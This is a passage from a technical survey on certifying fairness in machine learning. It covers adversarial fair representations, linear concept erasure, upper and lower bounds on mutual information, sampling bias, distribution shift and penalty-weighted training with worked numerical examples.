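Another way to make a representation fair is to train a second model, the adversary, to predict the group from Z. The encoder, which produces Z, learns to make the adversary fail while keeping Z useful for the main task. LAFTR (Madras et al., 2018) is a well-known method of this type.

If the adversary's loss is the usual log-loss, its success gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

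I(Z;A) ≥ H(A) + E[ ln r(A|Z) ]

where r(A|Z) is the probability that the adversary assigns to a person's actual group. The two sides are equal only if the adversary's probabilities are exactly right. Any weaker adversary understates the information, so a low value may mean either that Z contains little information about the group or that the adversary failed to find it. To get an upper bound, as *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* notes, the adversary must be optimal.

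Balunović and colleagues used the census records to test how much this matters. LAFTR's training adversary had one layer of 8 neurons, and they attacked the finished representation with a network of three layers of 200 neurons. For two other methods, MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting, they rescaled or otherwise preprocessed the representation before the attack. The table's last column converts the stronger adversary's accuracy into the gap of a classifier that copies its guesses, assuming the accuracy weights both groups equally.

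| Method | Accuracy, adversary of the training type | Accuracy, stronger adversary | Implied gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.7% | 74.5% | 49 |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.0% | 85.2% | 70 |
| LAFTR | 72.1% | 84.6% | 69 |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | not applicable | 59.6% | 19 |

MaxEnt-ARL's representation still allowed a gap of at least 70 points, even though its adversary did no better than chance at predicting the protected attribute.

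Recovering the protected attribute doesn't always require a larger network. Gupta and colleagues found that a classifier with the same design as the training adversary could learn nothing about sex from some of these representations. After they standardised each feature, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the same classifier predicted sex easily. Standardising doesn't change the mutual information, so the original representations must have contained the information in a form that the adversary's training couldn't use. Building a similar normalisation step into the MaxEnt-ARL adversary made little difference.

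The weakness also affects later classifiers. A few LAFTR representations gave small gaps when Gupta and colleagues trained logistic regression or support vector machines on them, but larger gaps with neural networks and random forests. They score each method from 0 to 1 by how much accuracy it preserves over the whole range of permitted gaps. LAFTR scored 0.235 with logistic regression and 0.089 with random forests. Their own method, FCRL, which penalises an estimated upper bound on the information, scored 0.309 and 0.303 respectively.

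Even an unrestricted adversary can give false reassurance if it has the wrong objective. Kairouz and colleagues consider a family of losses for the adversary. With log-loss and an optimal adversary, training minimises I(Z;A). With zero-one loss, which only counts wrong guesses, it minimises the probability of guessing the group correctly. That probability can reach its minimum while Z still depends on the group, although they state that every measure in the family reaches its minimum only under independence. Suppose a lender approves 10% of a group that makes up 1% of applicants, and 50% of everyone else. The best guess for any applicant, approved or refused, is the large group. This guess is right 99% of the time, the same as without the decision, yet the gap in approval rates is 40 points. Averaging the accuracy over the two groups with equal weight avoids this problem. An adversary that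 assigns refused applicants to the small group and approved applicants to the large one then scores 70%, and doubling that and subtracting 100% gives the gap of 40 points.

### Linear erasure and multi-class classifiers

Linear concept erasure restricts the adversary to linear models, which makes an exact solution possible. Researchers often apply it to the internal representations of language models, for example to remove gender from a representation of a text. *LEACE* (2023) defines the goal, linear guardedness, to mean that for any loss convex in the prediction, no linear predictor of the group does better than the best constant guess. This holds exactly when all groups have the same average representation.

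But Z can still contain a lot of information about group membership when the groups' averages are equal. Suppose Z has two coordinates. Half of the first group is at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half of the second group is at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so Z is linearly guarded, but a classifier that gives each of the four points its own category reveals everyone's group.

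Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, prove a general version of this result. The classifier can be a standard softmax model, which computes a linear score for each category and predicts the category with the highest score. The boundary between any two categories is a straight line, but several such lines together can separate groups that no single line could. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the full mutual information, which is ln 2 in the example when the groups are equal in size, but not in general to the part that linear models can extract.

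Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the result on short biographies labelled with each subject's gender and profession, using representations from the language model BERT. After linear erasure, softmax classifiers with four to eight categories could recover gender perfectly. These classifiers were trained specifically to reveal gender, so the experiment shows that recovery is possible but not that a typical profession classifier would allow it. When they trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of professions, the predictions revealed little about gender.

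The paper proves a positive result for yes-or-no linear classifiers. If the groups are equally large and no linear model guesses the group correctly more than 50% + ε of the time, the demographic parity gap of any such classifier is at most 2ε. For example, if the best linear model guesses the group correctly 52% of the time, the gap is at most 4 percentage points. The paper states the limit as 4ε because it adds the differences in both outcomes, which doubles the gap.

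This result requires a limit on accuracy. Linear guardedness in the LEACE sense doesn't provide one, because it covers only convex losses, and the loss corresponding to accuracy isn't convex. In the four-corner example, a linear classifier that approves only the people at (1, 1) approves half of the first group and nobody in the second, a gap of 50 percentage points. So linear guardedness doesn't always prevent gaps, even for yes-or-no classifiers, once they apply a cut-off.

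*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a paper on embeddings shared between tasks, adds that guardedness holds on the data used to fit the eraser but not necessarily on new data, and that nonlinear models may still recover the attribute. The paper also distinguishes guardedness over the whole population from guardedness within each value of the task's label, the version relevant to equal opportunity.

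### Encoders that allow exact certificates

An exact certificate requires the total variation distance between the groups' representations. Nobody can calculate this distance for an ordinary neural encoder, because many inputs may lead to the same Z and there is no formula for the distribution of Z. Two methods restrict the encoder to make the calculation possible.

Balunović and colleagues' Fair Normalizing Flows uses a separate normalizing flow, a neural network that can be run backwards, for each group. If the distribution of the original features is known, the change-of-variables formula gives the exact probability density of Z in each group. The optimal adversary chooses the group with the higher density, and its success on sampled data gives an estimate of the total variation distance. This distance has no useful gradient, so training minimises the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences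 in both directions. By Pinsker's inequality, the square of the distance is at most a quarter of that sum.

For categorical data, the best invertible encoder ranks the categories from most to least common within each group and releases the rank. Suppose 50%, 30% and 20% of one group live in the north, centre and south of a city, and 20%, 30% and 50% of the other do. The total variation distance between the groups is 0.30. After encoding, 50% of each group has code 1, 30% has code 2 and 20% has code 3, so the distance is zero. But code 1 now stands for north in the first group and south in the second, which makes predictions worse if repayment depends on the district.

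On the census records, the method guaranteed that no adversary could exceed 61.1% accuracy, which corresponds to a gap of 22 points. The strongest adversary tested reached 59.6%. On the Heritage Health data, the method reduced one classifier's demographic parity gap from 39 points to 8, while accuracy fell by 3.9%.

The certificate is exact only for the feature distributions the method assumes, which in practice are estimates. Balunović and colleagues prove that if each group's estimated distribution is within ε/2 of the true one in total variation, the certified distance is too low by at most ε. They acknowledge that ε often can't be computed. The method is also especially vulnerable to users who learn a person's group from another source, because the flows are invertible and anyone with the encoder can then recover that person's original features.

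FARE restricts the encoder to a finite number of outputs. A decision tree sorts people into k cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same Z. The total variation distance is then a finite sum over the cells. For the earlier score bands it was 0.20, which limits the gap to 20 points, whereas the bound from mutual information would be 26 points. Jovanović and colleagues estimate the mix of groups in each cell from data and add a margin for sampling error, so that each certified bound holds with 95% confidence. To keep these bounds low, they build the tree with a criterion that favours cells whose members have similar labels but come from a balanced mix of groups.

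In one test on the health data, a neural network trained on FARE's representation was 79.3% accurate and had a gap of 26.2 points, below the certificate of 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them for accuracy and half to make the gap as large as possible. None had a gap above the certificate. Even some of the classifiers trained for accuracy had larger gaps than the original network, which is a good argument for certifying the representation and not just one classifier.

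The certificates are often much looser when the representation is used for new tasks. Across five such tasks, representations whose measured gap was at most 20 points had certificates of 48 to 73 points. When the measured gap was at most 5 points, the certificates ranged from 12 to 57 points. Luo and colleagues also found that FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the target gap, and that they often had to use the same certificate for several targets. They suggest that a finite set of cells allows too little variation. The restriction also reduces accuracy somewhat, although in Jovanović and colleagues' main experiments FARE's best accuracy was within 1.5 points of that of a model trained on the original features.

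## Estimating dependence from data and carrying the bound to the population

The bounds so far start from the true dependence between output and group, but in practice a lender must estimate it from a sample of records. The bound on the gap is guaranteed only if the estimate is at least as large as the true value. Otherwise, the bound may be too low.

### Estimators that err on the low side

Most neural estimators of mutual information are designed to give lower bounds, so a low estimate doesn't guarantee that the dependence is small. An adversary's log-loss gives a lower bound on I(Z;A), as described earlier. MINE, another widely used estimator designed to give a lower bound, trains a network to distinguish actual pairs of representation and group from randomly matched pairs. Contrastive estimators are also designed to give lower bounds, and they train a network to pick out a person's actual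 match from a set of alternatives. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* warns that the estimate can fall arbitrarily far below the true mutual information when the adversary comes from a restricted family. Most methods also train the adversary for only one or a few steps at a time, so they don't reach the best adversary in the family.

A better network raises the estimate but doesn't make it an upper bound. No method can calculate a useful upper bound from samples alone if it has to work for every distribution of Z. Suppose Z takes a trillion equally likely values and an auditor has 10,000 records. The chance that any two records share a value is about 1 in 20,000. In one population, a coin flip decides each person's group regardless of Z, so I(Z;A) is zero. In another, a coin flip assigns one group to each value of Z in advance, so Z determines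 everyone's group and I(Z;A) is ln 2. Unless a value repeats, samples from the two populations look the same. A valid method must report at least ln 2 when Z determines the group, so it will also report at least ln 2 when Z is independent of the group.

An upper bound therefore requires extra knowledge about Z. In FARE, we know that Z can take only a small number of values, and in FCRL, we know the distribution of the noise that the encoder adds.

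### A bound from the discriminator's accuracy

Some researchers try to turn an adversary's accuracy into an upper bound. Sha, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FAST-CAD*, describe a system that diagnoses strokes from video and audio. They use adversaries, which they call discriminators, to remove age, gender and posture from its representation. Their Lemma 3 states that if a discriminator guesses the group correctly with probability ½ + ε, then

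I(Z;A) ≤ 2ε² ln G + H(A)(ε + O(ε²))

where G is the number of groups.

The lemma fails even for the best possible discriminator. Suppose there are two equal groups, and Z reveals the group of 2% of people and is noise for everyone else. The best discriminator classifies those 2% correctly, along with half of the rest, so its accuracy is 51% and ε is 0.01. The mutual information is 0.02 × ln 2, or 0.0139 nats. The lemma's leading terms sum to 0.0071, about half as much, and the O(ε²) term can't make up the difference when ε is small. The proof applies Pinsker's inequality in the wrong direction, as if a small total variation distance implied a small divergence.

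A correct version for two equal groups is

I(Z;A) ≤ 2ε ln 2

To derive the bound, let p be the probability that a person belongs to the first group, given their Z. The best guess is wrong with probability min(p, 1−p). The remaining uncertainty about the group, −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), is a concave function of p that is zero at 0 and 1 and ln 2 at ½, so it is at least 2 min(p, 1−p) ln 2. Averaging over everyone gives H(A|Z) ≥ 2(½ − ε) ln 2, and subtracting this from H(A) = ln 2 gives the bound, which the example meets exactly.

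The corrected bound still requires ½ + ε to be the accuracy of the best possible discriminator, measured on the whole population. Sha and colleagues trained a small network for each attribute and found accuracies exactly at chance, 33.3% for three age bands and 50.0% for gender and posture, compared with an average of 96.1% without adversarial training. But MaxEnt-ARL's own adversary also did no better than chance on its representation, and a stronger one did better. There is also sampling error, since an accuracy of 50% on a fifth of Sha and colleagues' 2,430 simulated subjects has a standard error of 2.3 points.

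Someone who knew the best possible accuracy at predicting the protected attribute wouldn't need mutual information to bound the gap. If that accuracy is 52%, the largest gap any classifier can produce between groups of equal size is 4 points, whereas the bound calculated from mutual information is 24 points, based on a value of 0.028 nats.

### FCRL's upper bound

FCRL's estimate starts from an identity:

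I(Z;A) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|A)

where X stands for a person's features. The encoder computes Z from X and independent noise, so once X is known, the group says nothing more about Z. By the chain rule, what Z reveals about the group is then everything it reveals about the person, minus what it reveals about the person beyond their group.

To get an upper bound on the difference, Gupta and colleagues bound I(Z;X) from above and I(Z;X|A), which they subtract, from below. For I(Z;X), they average the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each person's encoding from the standard normal distribution. This average exceeds I(Z;X) by the divergence of Z's overall distribution from the standard normal, so it is never too low. It is also easy to calculate, because each encoding is a normal distribution with a known mean and variance. For I(Z;X|A), they use a contrastive estimator that compares a person's own encoding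 with those of other members of the same group. Apart from sampling error, looseness in either bound can only make the result too high.

However, the result can be much too high. If the estimator compares M encodings, including the person's own, its value can't exceed ln M, which is 4.2 nats for M = 64. If Z holds 6 nats of information about people beyond their group, the upper bound on I(Z;A) is at least 1.8 nats, although I(Z;A) can't exceed 0.69 nats for two groups. McAllester and Stratos proved a similar limit for any method whose high-confidence lower bounds hold for every distribution. Those bounds can't grow faster than the logarithm of the sample size. This hardly matters for I(Z;A), which is small when there are few groups, but it does matter for I(Z;X|A), which can be many nats.

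In training, Gupta and colleagues also give the second term a weight of 2, because they found that this worked better. With this weight, even exact values would give

I(Z;X) − 2 I(Z;X|A) = I(Z;A) − I(Z;X|A)

which is below I(Z;A) whenever Z holds any information about people beyond their group. Suppose I(Z;X) is 3.0 nats and I(Z;X|A) is 2.8. The true dependence is 0.2 nats, enough to allow a gap of up to 63 points between equal groups, but the penalty is −2.6. The extra weight may well help training, since it rewards the encoder for keeping information unrelated to the group. An auditor who wants an upper bound for the finished model has to recalculate both terms on new data with a weight of 1.

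Two earlier methods use other upper bounds. MIFR drops the second term and limits I(Z;X) alone, which is valid but penalises all information about a person. CVIB keeps the second term but estimates it by how well a decoder can reconstruct the features. The decoder's bound includes the unknown entropy H(X|A), which is constant and so doesn't affect training, but its value is needed for a certificate. On the census records, with a small neural network as the later classifier, FCRL scored 0.307 on Gupta and colleagues' scale for the trade-off between accuracy and parity, compared with 0.251 for MIFR and 0.182 for CVIB.

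### The plug-in estimate and its bias

Dependence is much easier to estimate for yes-or-no decisions. A plug-in estimate puts the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information, which avoids training a network to detect the dependence. The error comes mostly from sampling, and the estimate is too high on average.

Suppose the decision is independent of the group. In a sample of n people, the two groups' approval rates will still differ by chance, and any difference makes the estimated mutual information positive. For a small gap Δ, mutual information is about π(1−π)Δ²/(2q(1−q)), where π is one group's share of the sample and q is the overall approval rate. The chance gap has mean zero and variance of about q(1−q)/(nπ(1−π)). Substituting this variance for Δ² gives an average estimate of about 1/(2n), whatever the group shares and approval rate.

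Xu's Proposition 3.1, in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, gives the leading bias for conditional mutual information:

E[estimate] − I(Ŷ;A|Y) ≈ K_Y (K_U − 1)(K_A − 1) / (2n)

Here K_Y, K_U and K_A are the numbers of possible labels, outputs and groups. If all three are 2, the bias is 1/n. For a batch of 128 records, the bias is about 0.008 nats, as much as a 12-point gap between equal groups would produce. A limit of 0.00125 nats, which guarantees a gap of at most 5 points for equal groups, is less than a sixth of that bias. With 10,000 records, the bias falls to 0.0001 nats.

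The bias grows quickly with the number of categories. One of Xu's datasets has 20 occupations and 9 groups, so the formula gives a bias of 3,040/(2n) nats. The bias is 0.0026 nats for the large version, which has 576,000 records, but 0.6 nats for the main version, which has about 2,500. The formula is only a rough guide for the main version, because there are fewer records than the 3,600 combinations of label, output and group. Still, it suggests that noise could dominate the estimate.

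Xu's training penalty averages predicted probabilities instead of counting decisions, and Xu treats the formula only as a reference when probabilities are averaged. The bias should usually be smaller in that case, because probabilities vary less than yes-or-no outcomes. If the scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the calculation above gives a bias about one sixth as large as for counted decisions. Even so, a penalty calculated on small batches partly penalises sampling noise, which is one reason to want FERMI's unbiased gradients.

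An estimate that is too high on average can still be too low in a particular sample. Suppose the true approval rates are 60% and 40%, and an auditor samples 64 people from each group. In about one sample in eight, the observed gap is 10 points or less, and the estimate is at most a quarter of the true 0.020 nats. Xu also proves that the estimate stays within C√(ln(2/δ)/n) of its average with probability 1 − δ. The proposition gives no numerical value for C, which depends on the probability of the rarest combination of categories, so an auditor can't use the result directly as a certificate.

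For a yes-or-no decision, putting a confidence interval on the gap itself is simpler. With approval rates near 50%, the 95% interval extends about 17 percentage points either side of the observed gap when each group has 64 people, and about 6 points when each has 500.

### From the training sample to the population

These intervals assume that the sample was not used to train the model. A model can fit its training records so closely that the gap is much smaller in those records than in the population.

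Zamani and colleagues bound this effect in their Theorem 14. Let κ be the information, in nats, that the trained model reveals about the groups and features of its n training records. If Δ_n is the gap in the training sample and p₀ and p₁ are the group shares, then

E|Δ − Δ_n| ≤ (1/p₀ + 1/p₁) √( (κ + ln 2) / (2n) )

In the proof, each group's average score is written as an average over all n records, in which members of the group have weight 1/p and everyone else has weight zero. Members of a rare group therefore have very large weights, which makes the average more sensitive to individual records. The term κ accounts for how far the model has adapted to the records.

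κ can rarely be calculated for a neural network, but it is easy to bound when a developer uses the sample only to choose between finished models. Choosing one of 20 models reveals at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats. If the developer chooses repeatedly, the bounds for each choice add up, even when earlier results determine the next set of options. The table shows the bound on the expected error for 10,000 records.

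| Use of the sample | κ (nats) | Equal groups (points) | Groups of 10% and 90% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model fixed in advance | 0 | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| Choosing one of 20 models | 3.0 | 5.4 | 15 |
| Ten successive choices, each from 20 options | 30 | 16 | 43 |

For a model trained directly on the sample, the only obvious limit on κ may be the model's size. A thousand parameters stored at 32 bits each could hold 22,000 nats, and with 10,000 records the bound would then exceed 100 points. The actual κ may be far lower, but the developer would have to show this.

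The theorem is also loose for small groups. When the developer tests a fixed model on groups of 10% and 90%, the observed gap has a standard error of at most 1.7 points, so the theorem's 6.5 points is several times too large. Zamani and colleagues note that the number of records needed for a given error grows as 1/p², where p is the smaller group's share, and attribute this to the larger range and variance of the weighted scores. However, the variance grows only as 1/p, so for a fixed model the extra factor of 1/p comes from using the range.

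The theorem has two further limits as an audit tool. First, it bounds the average error across samples, and an average error of 6.5 points guarantees only that the error is at most 65 points in 90% of samples. Second, it divides by each group's true population share instead of the number of its members in the sample. Suppose a lender approves everyone, and the 10% group has 1,060 members in the sample instead of the expected 1,000. The ordinary gap in approval rates is zero, but dividing by the true shares gives a gap of 6.7 points. Zamani and colleagues acknowledge that using the observed numbers would add another error term.

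Their Theorem 15 does the same for mutual information, but its bound is much weaker. For a yes-or-no decision, two groups, 10,000 records and κ = 0, the expected error can be up to 0.20 nats. Even if the sample showed no dependence, an error of that size would allow a gap of 64 points between groups of equal size, while the theorem for the gap would allow 2.4 points. The mutual information bound is weaker because its proof bounds the change in each entropy separately, and entropy can change steeply when a probability is close to zero. A lender that wants to limit the population gap and can measure the gap in its sample should therefore carry that gap over to the population, rather than the mutual information.

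### Experiments on fairness overfitting

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* measures how much the gap on training data understates the true gap. On COMPAS, with gender as the protected attribute, the gap was larger on test data than on training data for a standard model and for three models with fairness penalties. The difference was greatest with few training records. Some penalties reduced this difference slightly, while others increased it, sometimes doubling it.

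The paper's Theorem 1 bounds the expected difference. If we apply it to the full training sample and neither group is tiny, it is approximately

(1/p₀ + 1/p₁) √( I(W;V) / (2n) )

where W is the trained model and V the groups and features of its training records. This is the bound in Zamani and colleagues' theorem without the ln 2. The extra term there pays for covering the absolute error, whereas Theorem 1 covers only the average signed difference, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. The corresponding result for equalised odds depends on the smallest combination of group and label. If a group makes up 10% of people and a fifth of its members have a positive label, that combination has a share of 2%, and the factor in front of the square root rises from 11 to 100.

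Since I(W;V) is hard to calculate for a neural network, the paper also derives bounds that researchers can estimate by experiment. Records are paired, and a coin flip decides which one in each pair enters the training data. The bound then depends on how much information the difference between the gaps measured on the selected and unselected records gives about a coin flip. In the experiments, this bound stayed above the actual generalisation error and rose roughly in proportion to it. But each point in the results required 1,050 training runs. The bound also describes the training procedure on average, so it doesn't certify the one model that a lender wants to use.

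One simple remedy for the dependence on group sizes is to draw half of every training batch from each group. The table shows how this affects the demographic parity gap between the two genders in COMPAS test data, in percentage points. DiffDP directly penalises the difference in average predictions.

| Penalty | 250 records | 250, balanced batches | 2,500 records | 2,500, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
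| DiffDP | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| HSIC | 10.1 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Prejudice remover | 12.8 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

Balancing reduced the gap in every case, but by a factor of around ten only for DiffDP and HSIC with the larger samples. It made little difference for the prejudice remover, the mutual-information penalty. The paper treats the improvements as support for its theory, but less overfitting probably doesn't fully explain them. If overfitting were the main cause, a tenfold larger sample should have reduced HSIC's gap even without balancing, but the gap hardly fell. HSIC discounts gaps between groups of unequal size, so balancing the batches also makes the penalty stronger.

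### Testing a representation on held-out data

Luo and colleagues avoid the problem of bounding κ by setting records aside. In their procedure, FRG, the user chooses a limit on the demographic parity gap, ε, and an acceptable probability of failure, δ. The procedure then works in four steps:

1. It divides the records into a large part for training and a small part for testing, 90% and 10% in their experiments.
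2. On the training part, it looks for a useful representation that seems likely to pass the test. It widens the confidence interval at this stage, because trying many candidates on the same records makes the results look better than they are.
3. It trains an adversary on the training part to predict the group from the chosen representation.
4. It applies the adversary to the test part, pairs members of the two groups, and uses a Student's t-test to calculate a confidence interval for the difference in the adversary's predictions.

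FRG returns the representation if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". It doesn't test a second candidate on the same records, since repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

The test set has to be fairly large. With 1,000 people in each group and adversary predictions split evenly, an interval at δ = 0.1 extends about 3.7 percentage points either side of the measured gap. A representation could then pass a 5-point limit only if its measured gap was below 1.3 points.

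In experiments on census, health and income records, Luo and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and trained each method 20 times on different random samples. FRG returned a representation and kept its gaps within the limit, each at least 90% of the time. Of the six other methods, FARE also met the limits reliably. Most of the rest exceeded them too often, especially when the limit was strict or the later task was to predict the protected attribute. Some exceeded the limit on the test set after meeting it on a validation set. FRG's predictions were usually at least as good as those of the methods that met the limits.

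However, 20 runs are too few to confirm that the failure rate is at most 10%. Even with no failures, the 95% upper limit would be 14%.

A more basic limitation is that the proof assumes an optimal adversary, while the procedure uses a trained one. The t-test accounts for error in measuring the trained adversary's gap, but not for the possibility that another classifier has a larger gap. The guarantee therefore again depends partly on a lower bound. FARE's looser certificates avoid this problem because they cover every classifier.

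### When the population changes

A certificate for today's applicants may not hold for next year's. If the decision rule stays the same, a simple bound limits the change in the demographic parity gap. Let TV_a be the total variation distance between group a's old and new distributions of features. Group a's approval rate can't change by more than TV_a, so for two groups

|Δ_new − Δ_old| ≤ TV₀ + TV₁

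Suppose a lender has a certified gap of at most 5 points, and a new advertising campaign then replaces 10% of one group's applicants and 4% of the other's with different kinds of people. The gap can rise to 19 points (5 + 10 + 4). The same bound holds for the equal opportunity gap when the changes are measured among people with Y = 1.

The bound doesn't depend on the groups' shares of applicants, but a change in the whole population may be concentrated in one group. If 1% of applicants change, they could include every member of a group that makes up 1% of applicants, and that group's approval rate could change completely.

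Mutual information can also fall when the gap stays the same. Suppose a lender approves 55% of one group and 45% of another. If the groups go from equal sizes to 90% and 10% of applicants, the mutual information falls from 0.005 nats to about 0.002, although neither approval rate has changed. A lender that monitors only the penalty could mistake this fall for an improvement.

Total variation can exaggerate small changes. If everyone's income rises by 1%, hardly any applicant has exactly the same features as before, so the distance may be close to 1 even though few decisions change. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's features have to move to turn one population into the other. Its audit calculates the largest gap over all populations within a chosen distance, or radius, of the sample. It assumes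 that groups and labels are recorded correctly and that the share of people with each combination of group and label stays the same.

In the simplest version, each person can move by at most a distance r, so only people within r of the model's decision boundary can cross it. In the worst case, everyone within r who was refused in one group is approved, and everyone within r who was approved in the other is refused. The largest increase in the gap is therefore the share of the first group that is refused and within r of the boundary, plus the share of the second group that is approved and within r of it.

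Ehyaei and colleagues also give a simpler condition. The audited gap is at most ε if

|Δ| + P(distance to the boundary < r) / (smaller group's share) ≤ ε

The simpler condition can be very conservative for small groups. Suppose 2% of each group lies within distance r of the boundary, half of them refused and half approved. The exact increase is at most 2 points, but if the smaller group makes up 10% of people, the simpler condition allows for an increase of 20 points.

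Another version limits the average movement, so some people can move a long way if others don't move. Finding the worst case is then a knapsack problem, in which each person has a weight, based on their distance from the boundary, and a value, one divided by their group's share. The algorithm moves the people with the highest ratio of value to weight until it has used up the allowed movement. These tend to be members of the smaller group, because each of them changes their group's rate by more.

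Ehyaei and colleagues used eight datasets to show how unstable ordinary audits are. They drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 records from each and measured several fairness gaps, both with a fixed model and with a new model trained on each sample. The gaps varied widely even when the model was fixed, particularly on a dataset of home-equity loan applications. On that dataset, they then trained 10,000 models, each on 1,000 records, and calculated the worst-case gap with a radius of 0.01. The worst-case gap was usually larger than the model's gap on the full dataset, whereas the ordinary estimate could be too low.

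Their Theorem 4 guarantees, with high probability, that the worst-case figure covers the true gap if the sample is large enough. One of its conditions is that the number of records, n, exceeds α²/r², where r is the radius and α depends on the number and range of the model's parameters. With 1,000 records and a radius of 0.01, α would have to be below 0.32. The theorem doesn't give a numerical value for α, so the experiment supports the method but doesn't show that the guarantee applied. An auditor who wanted to cover a future change of size r as well as sampling error would have to use a radius of r + α/√n.

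## What training with a penalty attains

A small value of the dependence measure D can bound the fairness gap, but adding D to the training loss as a penalty doesn't guarantee that D will be small. Training minimises L + λD, where L is the average prediction loss and λ is the weight on the penalty. When λ is low, the model's predictions can still depend heavily on the protected attribute if that lowers L enough.

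### How large the weight has to be

A guarantee exists if training finds the global minimum of L + λD. To derive it, compare that minimum with the best constant predictor, which gives everyone the same score. Its dependence is zero and its loss is L_const. Let L_λ and D_λ be the loss and the dependence at the global minimum. The objective there can't be higher than it is for the constant predictor, so L_λ + λD_λ ≤ L_const, and hence

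D_λ ≤ (L_const − L_λ) / λ

The only requirement is that the model can produce constant scores, as any logistic regression or neural network with an intercept can.

In the version of the census records used in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) report that 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have a high income, and that women make up about a third of the file. About 25% of all people in the file have a high income, so the best constant predictor has a log-loss of 0.56 nats. Suppose the penalised model's log-loss is 0.32 nats, which is 0.24 lower. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 percentage points when one group makes up a third of the file, the mutual information must be at most 2 × ⅓ × ⅔ × 0.05², or 0.0011 nats. The bound on D_λ guarantees this only if λ is at least about 216. At λ = 1, the bound allows mutual information of 0.24 nats and a gap of 73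 percentage points.

A developer can choose λ before training the penalised model by replacing L_λ with the lowest loss possible without a penalty, which is never higher than L_λ.

A much smaller weight is often enough, because the constant predictor is a poor model and the same argument works with any other model that has no dependence on the protected attribute. If one exists whose loss is only 0.03 nats above L_λ, a weight of 27 suffices. Near parity, even that is larger than needed, because the loss saved by allowing a small gap is roughly proportional to the gap, while mutual information grows with its square. Doubling λ therefore roughly halves the gap at the minimum but lowers the guaranteed ceiling by only 29%. For example, if the lowest achievable loss falls by 0.03 nats along a parabola as the gap widens from 0 to 19 points, a weight of about 4 gives a gap of 5 points.

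Raising λ can't increase the dependence at the global minimum. If models 1 and 2 are optimal for weights λ₁ < λ₂, then

L₁ + λ₁D₁ ≤ L₂ + λ₁D₂ and L₂ + λ₂D₂ ≤ L₁ + λ₂D₁

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(D₂ − D₁) ≤ 0, so D₂ ≤ D₁. If a higher weight produces a larger gap in an experiment, either training did not reach the minimum or the measured gap was not the penalised quantity, for example because it was computed on test data.

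Some methods don't use a fixed penalty weight. In *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, Xu divides the prediction loss and the penalty by the sizes of their current gradients, then combines them in proportions 1 − λ and λ. At λ = 0.5, if the gradients have sizes 0.1 for the loss and 0.001 for the penalty, the effective weight on the penalty is 100. The penalty's gradient shrinks as the violation does, so the effective weight rises during training. This may help bring the violation close to zero, but the bound above doesn't apply to this λ.

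### Why the attained value has to be measured

Neural networks have non-convex objectives, and theory typically guarantees only that training reaches an approximate stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero, rather than a global minimum. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* describes this as generally the best one can hope for in polynomial time.

A small gradient doesn't imply a small penalty. Consider two equal groups in which the label coincides with the group, and a model with a single weight w. The model gives one group the score 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and the other the score 1/(1 + e^w). With a penalty weight of λ = 10, the global minimum is near w = 0.18, where the mutual information between the group and decisions drawn at random according to the scores is 0.004 nats. At w = 10, the scores are almost exactly 1 and 0, the mutual information is 0.69 nats and the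 objective is about ten times its minimum. But the gradient is only 0.0045, because scores so close to 0 or 1 barely change with w. Training could start from such a point if a developer added the penalty to a confident model trained without it.

The developer therefore has to calculate D for the finished model. Neither λ nor a convergence theorem can replace that number.

### FERMI's algorithm

Large models usually train on small batches of records, which give biased estimates of chi-squared dependence. This measure divides by the overall rate of each decision, and a ratio calculated from a small batch does not, on average, equal the ratio for the full data. For example, a batch of one record contains only one group, so a plug-in penalty calculated from it is always zero.

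Lowy and colleagues avoid the division by writing chi-squared dependence as a maximum over a matrix W, with one entry for each pair of a decision and a group:

χ²(Ŷ;A) = max over W of Σ over ŷ, a of [ 2 w(ŷ,a) P(ŷ,a)/√p_a − w(ŷ,a)² P(ŷ) ] − 1

Each bracket is a downward-opening parabola in w(ŷ,a). It peaks at w(ŷ,a) = P(ŷ,a)/(√p_a P(ŷ)), where the bracket equals P(ŷ,a)²/(p_a P(ŷ)). Adding these maximum values and subtracting 1 gives the definition of χ².

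For a fixed W, the expression is linear in P(ŷ,a) and P(ŷ), which are averages of predicted probabilities over the records. The group shares p_a depend only on the data, so the algorithm computes them once at the start. Each record then contributes a separate term, so the gradient from a random batch, even a batch of one record, is an unbiased estimate of the full-data gradient.

At each step, FERMI draws a batch, updates the model's parameters to reduce the prediction loss plus λ times the expression, and updates W to increase the expression. This resembles adversarial training, but the adversary, W, is a small table instead of a network, and its best entries can be computed with a formula.

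With any other W, the expression is below χ², so a value logged during training can understate the dependence. A bound on the gap should therefore use χ² recalculated from the finished model's predictions.

Lowy and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that FERMI reaches a point with an expected gradient norm of at most ε after a number of gradient evaluations of order 1/ε⁵. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound on the number of evaluations by 32, and a larger λ increases it further. The theorem assumes that the loss and the predicted probabilities are smooth, that every group occurs in the data, and that no decision's average probability approaches zero. They also say that FERMI can achieve any trade-off between accuracy and fairness by choosing λ, but add in a footnote that this holds only to the extent that a stationary point corresponds to a minimiser.

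Theorem 2 extends the result to the population objective for a version of FERMI that uses each record only once. It requires the number of records to be large enough but gives no threshold.

### The extension to other divergences

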